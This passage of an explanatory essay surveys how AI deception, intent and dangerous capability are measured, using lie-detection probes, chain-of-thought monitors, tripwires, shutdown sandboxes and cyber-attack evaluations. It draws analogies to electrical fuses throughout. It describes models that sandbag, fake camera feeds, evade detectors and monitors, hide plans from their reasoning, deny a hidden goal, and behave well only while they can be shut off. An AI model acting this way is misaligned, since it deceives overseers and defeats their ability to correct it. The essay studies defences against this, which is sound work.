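p × [1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p) × (1 − x²)

The slope of this expression with respect to x is 2(p − x), which is zero when x = p, so the honest announcement earns the most money. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model cannot receive the money and may have no interest in it.

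Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They feed the model statements labelled true or false and adjust the probe until its output matches the labels. Levinstein and Herrmann object that the probe may detect something other than truth. People can label only statements they are sure of, and most of those are also commonly believed, easy to check online and written like an encyclopaedia. A probe that detected any of these features would score just as well. Levinstein and Herrmann's own probes did well on plain statements but mostly worse than chance on negated ones.

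Another method does without labels and looks for a pattern in which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. This does not isolate truth either. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

so "true and widely believed" passes the test as well as "true" does.

A probe that can tell true statements from false ones might still not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle whose share tips are always wrong. His nephew can forecast well using only these tips, by reversing them, but the uncle doesn't believe the reversed forecasts, because he doesn't act on them. A probe could likewise extract information that plays no part in what the model does, in which case removing that information wouldn't change the model's behavior.

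### Capability and intent

A dangerous capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops. A successful test proves that the capability exists, but a failed one may mean only that the testers asked in the wrong way or that the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A fuse's ability to break a current of 10,000 A is also a disposition, but makers can establish it by destroying samples, because the next fuse off the line will behave like the last. Testing a model is less conclusive, even though its copies are more alike than fuses, because the same copy may fail with one prompt and succeed with another, or with a tool that the testers did not provide.

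Capability also doesn't meet the condition that more of the measured quantity is always worse. Knowing how a disease spreads helps both someone designing a vaccine and someone planning an attack, and the knowledge does no harm until somebody uses it.

Harmful intent raises a different difficulty. A worried parent and a poisoner might use exactly the same words to ask which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. A detector that measures only the words must give both the same reading, however accurate it is. A breaker's magnetic trip has the same problem, because switching on cold lamps can draw as much current as a weak short circuit. Engineers improved on it by measuring something else. An AI company can likewise look at who is asking and what they asked before, but a person or program then has to weigh that evidence of the asker's purpose.

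Any goals the model itself has are no easier to identify. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people understand too little about how large networks work to tell whether they contain goals. It adds that watching a system from outside, without understanding its mechanism, can never give a general guarantee of what it will do.

### The vault and the missing diamond

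Measuring the state of the world, instead of what the AI believes or wants, can also fail, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so a predictor works out what the camera will show after each plan, and the system carries out the plan whose picture looks best to a human judge. Every sensor reads normal whether the plan stops a thief or lets the thief take the diamond and feeds the camera a picture of it.

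More sensors would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour them. But the owners would then be adding cameras to protect the diamond from their own security system, and a sufficiently elaborate plan might fool all the cameras together. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is in the vault. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not have predicted the false picture. The question is only about the vault, so answering it doesn't require a theory of what the AI is trying to do.

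The owners train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using what the predictor has worked out. They can grade its answers only in situations simple enough for them to understand, and two very different reporters would get perfect scores there. One is a translator, which puts the predictor's own picture of events into human terms, and the other is a simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, and then the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the owners make any mistakes in grading, the simulator scores higher than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

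Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent training as a causal diagram in which trainers can base rewards only on what they observe. In their example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rain and wind, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. Nobody recorded sunshine, so no reward can depend on it directly. They prove that no training by feedback on behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training might still work most of the time, but the graded answers would not show whether it had worked in a particular case. The theorem does not cover methods that examine the model's internals.

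Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, describes continued work on telling the real diamond from the faked picture. More than four years after the original report, Friedl and colleagues were still inviting other researchers to propose solutions.

### Why a good measure can stop working

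The camera is a good guide to whether the diamond is safe as long as nothing is searching for plans that look good on camera. The system in the vault does search for such plans, so it could tamper with the camera without any wish to deceive. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 tampers with the camera and gives a perfect picture, and that no honest plan looks quite as good. A weak system that compares 100 plans has a 1 percent chance of finding a tampering plan, while a stronger one that compares 100,000 has a chance above 99.99 percent. If either system finds one, it will choose it because it chooses whatever looks best.

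In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky gives the human example of Volkswagen, which programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can similarly learn through training to evade a detector that reads its internals.

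A short circuit does not try out different paths and keep the ones that leave the fuse intact. Some treadmills trip arc-fault breakers, but only by accident, and a manufacturer can add a treadmill to its breaker tests without causing treadmills to behave differently.

### Karnofsky's four problems

Karnofsky would like AI safety research to resemble car safety research, where a crash in the laboratory gives a fairly good idea of a crash on the road. He gives four reasons why a good test result for an AI system may be weaker evidence of safety.

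Good behaviour and skill at hiding bad behaviour look alike, which he calls the Lance Armstrong problem. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times while many of his rivals failed drug tests, and investigators concluded only years later that he had doped throughout his career. If researchers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving less often, they may have made it more honest or better at avoiding detection.

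The King Lear problem is that an AI system may behave well for as long as people can switch it off and differently when they no longer can. Lear's daughters likewise flattered him while he was dividing his kingdom and turned on him once they had it. Nobody can safely test an AI system by giving up the ability to switch it off, whereas Shea could start real electrical fires in Eaton's laboratory.

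Karnofsky's lab mice problem is that the AI systems he worried about did not yet exist, so researchers were like doctors who could experiment only on mice. He expected this to be temporary and wanted people to build deceptive models on purpose to study them. Researchers have since built such models. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested several detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

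The first contact problem is that planning for AI systems far more capable than any human is like planning to meet extraterrestrials, because there has never been a comparable case. Forbes could design a conductor far larger than any yet built because the laws of heat and resistance also hold at that size, but nobody has a similar law for extrapolating to AI systems beyond human ability.

Karnofsky suspects that regulators caught Volkswagen because they could test its cars on the road and understand the device it used to cheat on emissions tests. There is no safe equivalent of a road test for an AI system that could overpower people, but there might be a safe way to understand how such a system works.

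### The case for looking inside

Researchers can examine a language model in ways that no interrogator can examine a suspect. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that they can read every number inside the model, change one and see what follows, and restart the model from an identical state as often as they like. Karnofsky thinks an AI would find it quite a bit harder to make its internals misleading than to behave misleadingly, though he allows that a system far beyond human ability might manage it.

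Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal pattern a belief. It should usually match the truth (accuracy), be logically consistent (coherence) and work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the model should draw on it to produce its output (use). *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applied these tests to large models and found strong accuracy. Pushing activations along a direction identified by a probe reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate, and uniformity depended on training the probe with varied data.

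So there may well be something to measure, but what counts as a lie is still uncertain in some cases. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found such cases when they had models play characters such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tried failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. Whether they should flag them depends on the detector's purpose, since a user who asked for a conspiracy theorist has not been deceived by getting one.

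Herrmann and Levinstein say that a pattern can meet their requirements to varying degrees. That is reasonable for research, but a cut-off needs a set value. For PVC cable, the value comes from the temperature at which the plastic fails. Nothing comparable determines how strongly the probe must read "false" before someone should stop a model. Developers would have to choose the value by testing the probe on known lies and counting its misses and false alarms.

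### Tripwires and metered actions

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested monitoring an AI system with tripwires that shut it down if it appears to behave dangerously. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy divide tripwires into two kinds. A semantic tripwire responds to the content of the system's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire responds to something that needs no interpretation, such as a change the system has made to its own code. They considered semantic tripwires impossible to design in detail at the time and advised researchers to work on technical ones.

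Technical tripwires come much closer to a fuse. If a program has no permission to change its own code, the limit on such changes is zero, and nobody needs to study past accidents to find it. But crossing that limit does not prove danger, and Babcock and colleagues worry that developers will ignore or disable tripwires that seem to give false alarms, as householders did with fuses that blew too often. They also want to keep the tripwires out of the memory that the AI can read, so that it cannot study them and find a way around them.

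An AI system harms nobody until it affects something outside itself, whatever it believes or intends. A model on a server can do that mainly through its outputs, such as text sent to a person or commands sent to another computer. Its operator controls the channels that carry these outputs, and so can count, check or block them without determining what the model believes.

In the strictest arrangement that Babcock and colleagues describe, an AI may answer only a small number of yes/no questions, so that it can say too little to persuade its operators to do anything. Twenty such answers can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, different messages, and the AI cannot convey more than that however cunning it is. Babcock and colleagues expect developers in a competitive field to reject such restrictions, because anyone who adopted them would fall behind.

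A looser limit makes the system useful but the count less informative, since a one-line command can delete a company's records while a million words of fiction may harm nobody. The operator then has to examine what each action does in context, because the same command may be routine maintenance on one machine and sabotage on another. The channels are also hard to close completely. Babcock and colleagues mention that an AI could send signals by varying its power consumption, and a person persuaded by a harmless-looking message can act on the AI's behalf.

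An automatic device has the advantage of acting faster than people can. *Can't we just unplug it?* warns that an AI system may become powerful too quickly for people to react, though its author expects faster shutdown mechanisms to help only a little. The essay also describes a problem that rarely arises with a house fuse. Once livelihoods depend on an AI system, shutting it off does damage, and the people who would suffer have a reason to resist.

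### A deliberately weak enclosure

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes a device that responds to an AI's capability much as the strip in a fuse responds to current. He compares it to a valve that opens when pressure reaches a certain level. He puts the AI inside two sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments. The outer one is as strong as its designers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability could break out of it. Between the two is a switch that turns the AI off.

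The designers might build in puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating the operators. They might also set up a website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it, so that an AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could get out at once.

An AI with a task ordinarily has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as Stuart Russell puts it, a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Conitzer therefore makes being switched off the AI's main goal and useful work its second, building on earlier proposals by Martin and colleagues and by Goldstein and Robinson. The AI does the work unless it is strong enough to get out, in which case it gets out and turns itself off. It still reacts to the device that measures it, but it tries to set the device off instead of evading it.

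Conitzer describes an AI's capabilities as a list of numbers, one for each ability. He writes c for any dangerous list, and a for another that is lower in every entry. His argument that nobody will ever build an AI with capabilities c rests on four assumptions:

1. Capabilities a, or anything above them, are enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
2. People will try out an AI with capabilities b, between a and c, before they try anything stronger.
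3. That AI will immediately break out and press the switch.
4. People will then stop building stronger AI.

If all four assumptions hold, the AI with capabilities b comes first and turns itself off, and development ends before anyone reaches c. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and says he states them to show how hard it is to make the arrangement foolproof.

An engineer can check the fuse's version of the first assumption by comparing the fuse's I²t with the cable's. Conitzer's designers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability and provide a way out for each, since an AI might be poor at the puzzles and still dangerous in some other way. The second assumption rules out sudden jumps in capability, whereas a fuse handles jumps in current well because a larger current melts it sooner.

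The comparison is weakest at the third assumption. Metal must melt at its melting point, but the AI has to choose the switch, and training may produce a system that only appears to have the goal its makers intended. The AI might finish its other work first if earlier training taught it to complete every task. It might also make large changes in the world to make sure its shutdown succeeds. Conitzer also considers an AI that stays inside for years, then solves a puzzle and shuts down once people depend on it. He suggests using puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

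The fourth assumption is about what people do after a shutdown. They might make the inner sandbox a little stronger and restart the AI, much as a householder might replace a blown 15 A fuse with a 20 A one.

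## Experiments on detecting deception

Researchers have built detectors for deception before agreeing on what it is. Some detectors analyze a model's activations while it answers, and others analyze its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering or acting. Researchers count the detectors' misses and false alarms, much as a testing laboratory does for breakers, but almost all the lies in these experiments came from models that were asked or trained to lie.

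### Building a probe

To build a probe, researchers first collect examples of honesty and deception. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used 306 pairs of examples. In one pair, the user tells the model to give accurate information in one example and false information in the other, and the reply in both is that the world's largest mammal is the blue whale. Only the instruction differs, so the probe cannot succeed by recognising words in the reply.

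The researchers then run the examples through the model and record its activations. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the token as a long list of numbers. The largest model that Kumar (2026) tested in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* has 62 layers, each with 5,376 numbers per token.

The third step is to fit a linear classifier to these numbers. If h₁ to hₙ are the activations at one layer, the probe computes a score

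s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

and turns it into a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A computer adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for the deceptive examples and close to 0 for the honest ones. Researchers usually score a whole reply by averaging the scores of its tokens.

Finally, someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which the detector trips. Casademunt and colleagues ran their probe on 10,000 samples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests and answers, and set the threshold so that 1 percent of these harmless samples, about 100, exceeded it.

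That threshold is set using only harmless conversations, so it fixes the rate of false alarms. Only a test on real deceptions can show how many the probe misses. Preece got his constants from the dangerous event itself, by raising the current until the metal melted. The probe's threshold would change if the harmless conversations were about something else, whereas copper's melting point is the same whatever the copper is used for.

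Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive examples when the threshold is set to give few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsified reports by AI agents, with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold where it flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the falsifying runs. When it flagged 1 percent of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9 percent.

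### A catch rate of 96 percent, corrected to 73

The best-known experiment is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. They trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, then tested them on quite different material. According to *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), the test sets include roleplaying, sandbagging and two versions of an insider-trading scenario. In that scenario, a model acting as a trading bot receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information.

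According to Kumar, the AUROC reached 0.999 on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Cooney says the reported catch rate was at least 96 percent with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, which would be respectable for a safety device.

Cooney could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe gives each reply the average score of its tokens, so the threshold should be a score that 1 percent of harmless replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the harmless replies and took the score that 1 percent of tokens exceeded. This gave long replies more weight than short ones and did not hold the share of harmless replies that trip the probe at 1 percent. With the threshold corrected, the catch rate on the roleplaying set fell from about 96 percent to 73.2 percent.

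The original experimenters had warned that the threshold was unstable, and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the catch rate. Catching 73 percent is still a real signal, but it would be hard to act on if deception were rare. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, then among 100,000 replies the probe would catch 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and flag 999 honest ones, so about one alarm in 15 would be correct.

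### Models trained to lie

When a model is told to lie, a probe may respond to the instruction rather than to the lie. Models that lie because of their training are a harder test. Kretschmar and colleagues included both kinds of lying in *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of test settings for lie detectors. According to Cooney, they found that probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type performed close to chance in many settings, as did an older method that asks the model unrelated questions after a suspected lie.

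Cooney suspected that some of the labels were wrong. In one setting of *Liars' Bench*, a model under pressure not to help with something harmful wrongly answers a question it can otherwise get right. He had another model check the labels for Llama 3.3 70B, and it disagreed with 34 percent of the "lie" labels and 13 percent of the "honest" ones. The checking model makes mistakes too, but with this much disagreement, a low score may partly reflect wrong labels.

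He therefore trained models whose beliefs he could check in other ways. He trained one to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing this. It used feminine endings for the speaker when it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. Cooney trained a matching model to believe that its user was a man. On questions unlike those in their training, the better of two such pairs showed the trained belief in 78 percent of cases on average. Models that he had trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94 percent of new maths questions.

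The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so a detector that never flags a lie scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
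| Probe trained on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

In the top row, the AUROC is 0.75 but balanced accuracy is barely better than chance. The probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary conversation, which a cut-off depends on, was wrong for these models. A better threshold might exist for each model, though finding it would require first knowing which of that model's statements were lies.

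### The missing examples

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this lack of known cases is the main obstacle to the field. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also co-authored the Goldowsky-Dill experiment. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Measuring how often a detector misses it requires a set of cases that are certainly strategic deception, and they argue that no such set exists.

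Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, without any idea of what the predator is thinking. A dog that whines to be let out when it only wants to play in the garden may have learned just that whining opens the door. An experimenter could test this by watching how the dog responds when its owner is clearly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice has probably learned a similar habit, so a detector that catches it may be recognising that habit rather than an intention to deceive.

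Roleplay also makes the labels doubtful. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret agent who must tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a thriller-style scene, including a description of its own posture. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to make anyone believe anything. When they asked Gemini who would most likely write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

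An instruction may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini now believes the claim, it is being honest when it calls itself Qwen, even though the reply would count as a lie under an answer key.

Casademunt and colleagues tested lie detection on lies that no experimenter had planted. Models from Chinese developers often give false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently know the facts. On one of two Qwen models, a probe trained on unrelated statements did about as well as asking the model to judge its own answer, and on the other it did worse. Self-judgement performed nearly as well as an uncensored model. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that lie detection may be surprisingly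 easy.

Detection may be easy for this kind of falsehood. The developers trained the models to avoid certain subjects, and a model that readily labels its own answer as false shows little sign of trying to hide the truth. By Smith and colleagues' standard, the censored answers could be as reflexive as an opossum playing dead.

Smith and colleagues do not claim that detectors will fail on strategic deception. A probe trained on simple lies might work on elaborate ones, but nobody can currently test this. A poor result in the laboratory is not conclusive either, because a detector that responded only to strategic deception would rightly ignore reflexes. Researchers can use laboratory lies to show that activations carry some signal, to compare detectors, and to find out why one fails, but they cannot use them to measure the miss rate for a model that deceives on its own initiative. Preece, by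 contrast, could apply his constants to installed wires because they were made of the same copper as his samples.

Agents may eventually provide better examples than chatbots. A chatbot's statements are the main evidence of its beliefs, but an agent also takes actions, which can contradict what it reports. Smith and colleagues see promise in this but expect such cases to be at least as hard to label, because odd behaviour has more innocent explanations in a real task.

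### What the probe responds to

Kumar's experiments illustrate the labelling problem. He told models of four sizes to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and his probes separated the two conditions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. But in 29 to 41 percent of the cases labelled deceptive, the model had ignored the instruction and given the right answer. The probes scored these cases as highly as the actual lies. They were detecting either an intention to deceive or just the instruction to do so, and Kumar acknowledges that the result fits both explanations.

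The probes also did badly on other kinds of deception. On the largest model, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.46 on roleplay and 0.147 on a set where models contradict their own beliefs. A value as far below 0.5 as 0.147 means the probe usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

Some of this fragility comes from narrow training data. Probes trained on plain answers fell to chance on the largest model when the answers were in an unusual style, such as Shakespearean English. When Kumar added four styles to the training examples and tested on four others, the average AUROC recovered to about 0.98. He leaves open whether any of his findings apply to deception that no prompt requested.

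Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation FAR.AI, took the lesson about training data much further in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, half of which contain a falsehood. They avoided the question of intent by looking for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false. In most of the examples, the transcript contains the proof of that belief, as when a model misreports the result of a search it has just made.

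Smith and colleagues had considered this change of target. It makes examples easier to obtain and still covers any system that deceives by stating falsehoods. But it leaves out deception through true but misleading statements, and researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents that had a legitimate job and, in some runs, secret instructions to do a second one. After each action, they asked the agent a question, such as whether it had done anything the user had not requested. They supplied the answers "yes" and "no" in turn and compared the probe's scores for the two. Each score serves as a reference for the other, which cancels some of the variation between situations.

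The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best alternative, a language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was larger when the false alarm rate was held to 1 percent, where one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps the agent took after starting its secret task. That probe also took far less compute to run than a second language model.

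These are the strongest results so far, but conditions in service would be harder. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the harmless steps of the same test, whereas an operator has to set it beforehand. In the longer of the two sets of tasks, general questions produced too many false trips, so they asked specifically about a hidden side task. An operator would not know in advance what to ask about. The 1 percent also applies to each step. If errors on different steps were independent, an agent that took 50 harmless steps would trip the detector at least once in

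1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent of its runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues themselves name false positives as a possible problem in realistic use.

They also revisited seven of Cooney's types of trained liar and added one of their own. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, much better than Cooney's results. Asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing how likely it was to answer "yes" or "no" did about as well, with a median of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. Much of the improvement may therefore not depend on reading the model's internals.

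The model they added steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so, but treats users of the free service normally. When a business customer asked about the hidden goal, the probe caught 94 percent of the false denials, with a false alarm rate of 2 percent. When a free user asked, it flagged 2 percent of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when serving free users. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, but an inspector who tested the model only as a free user would find nothing wrong with it.

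### Reading the chain of thought

Deception is much easier to detect when a model's written reasoning contains the plan. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading this reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone. Another language model usually does the reading and rates how suspicious a passage looks.

Cooney also tested a model that read the reasoning of the models being checked. On his models trained to lie, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well ahead of every probe. He warns that his method favoured this approach, because he had discarded any reply whose reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief. On instructed lies, it reached 0.95 or more for many recent models but only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no separate reasoning.

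The same selection problem arises whenever researchers use the chain of thought to label responses as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues point out that any deception the model does not write down is then labelled honest. A detector could get a perfect score by recognising only written plans to deceive, and researchers would not learn whether it could recognise unwritten deception.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In an unfaithful one, for example, a hint in the question can change the model's answer while the model writes as if it had worked the answer out independently. Smith and colleagues think the written reasoning is a sound basis for labels with current models, because these models still need to write out a complicated plan to carry it out. They say this could change if models do more work between tokens, write in a private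 code, or reason in a form that is not language.

### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Training can also make a chain of thought less informative. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Suppose a model cheats on 10 coding tasks out of 100 and mentions it in its reasoning on 8 of them. A grader that reads the reasoning will mark down those 8. The model can then improve its score either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. After this training, a monitor that reads the reasoning finds no admissions and cannot tell whether the model has stopped cheating or still cheats on all 10 tasks.

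*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) warns that penalizing a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions. The equivalent in wiring would be a wire whose temperature became harder to detect each time a fuse blew. The remedy is to let graders see only the model's actions and final answer, so that training doesn't reward innocent-looking reasoning. A separate monitor can then read the reasoning.

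It is hard to keep graders from influencing a model's chain of thought. In some training runs for recent OpenAI models, graders accidentally had access to it. OpenAI published an analysis of the consequences, and Redwood Research mostly agrees with that analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention numerous incidents in which developers of leading models accidentally put training pressure on the reasoning. A grader that sees only the answers might still influence how the model reasons if it rewards answers that look innocent.

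### The signal weakens in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, acknowledges that the company can monitor Astra less well than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent for such control, up from 16.1 percent for Sol.

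When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests undetected and could sometimes get past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no sign of hidden messages in the model's reasoning, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, OpenAI's technical account of the model, as reporting that the model was also harder to monitor on the standard evaluations.

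OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If those flags depend partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from Astra writing fewer incriminating things there. This is Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem in a commercial product. Counting misbehaviour based only on Astra's actions would help show how much of the drop reflects better behaviour.

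Astra uses looped Transformers, which run some of their layers repeatedly before producing a token, so more of the work can happen without any text. Forkast blames this design for making the model's reasoning harder to read. The safety experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were more concerned about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable. OpenAI has published many of its monitorability tests so that other developers can report results on the same scale.

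### Detectors as one layer among several

A detector can be useful even if it is not reliable enough to use alone. Cooney distinguishes a strong hope, that detectors will support confident claims about beliefs, such as that a model has at least a 95 percent probability of not believing it has a certain goal, from a weak one. The weak hope is that detectors will help auditors who also have other evidence. He considers the strong hope well out of reach and the weak one plausible. Auditors can use a signal that accompanies misbehaviour to decide where to look, even if it does not detect lying itself.

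Combining detectors can reduce misses considerably. Suppose that a probe misses 27 percent of lies and a monitor of the chain of thought misses 20 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss only

0.27 × 0.20 = 0.054

or about 5 percent. If each has 1 percent false trips, the pair has about 2 percent. Household wiring benefits in the same way from having a breaker and a residual-current device, because a fault that escapes one often trips the other.

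The calculation fails if one cause defeats both detectors. For example, if a model has come to believe its own false statement, neither detector has anything to find. But if a model only stops writing down its plans, the detector that reads its reasoning will miss them, while the probe may be unaffected. This is one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' main arguments for probes.

OpenAI regards the model's own good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. For Astra, it extended monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, which it says requires significant computing power. Inside the company, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitoring system pages staff, who can stop the work if they judge it necessary.

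## Tests of dangerous capability and the decisions taken on them

Dangerous capability is easier to demonstrate than deception or harmful intent, because a model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so. A model's failure to break in proves much less, but developers still have to use such tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

### How a test produces a number

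Testers choose tasks with outcomes they can check, such as retrieving a hidden file or repairing a faulty program. They connect the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, see the output and try again. They decide how many attempts the model gets and how many tokens it can use on each, then score the results.

Each of these choices affects the number. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts at a task. If testers report the average, it scores 30 percent. If they count the task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the chance of a pass is

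1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

The average matters to someone who relies on the model for daily work, but an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed has more reason to care about the 83 percent.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it requires 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

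A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the newer version would outperform the older one on The Last Ones by this much about 18 percent of the time by chance, even if both were equally good at it. The success on the second network makes chance a less likely explanation.

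Testers can see whether a model has taken over a network without a theory of its beliefs. But the test networks had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. The model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so its success rate is a minimum for undefended networks.

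### Time horizons

A success rate depends on how hard the tasks are. To compare models over several years, testers also estimate a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. They measure length by how long a human expert takes. The usual method is to fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. If an expert needs time t for a task, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

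p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. For an 80 percent chance, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4. If β is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon.

AISI uses an 80 percent success rate for its cyber tasks. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed at that rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates of the time needed for the others.

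The method needs failures as well as successes. If a model solves every task, any sufficiently large h fits the results. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI could not tell at what task length the model's success rate would start to fall.

AISI limits the models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Someone who wanted to know how dangerous the newest model is would need the figure without the limit.

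### Three readings for one model

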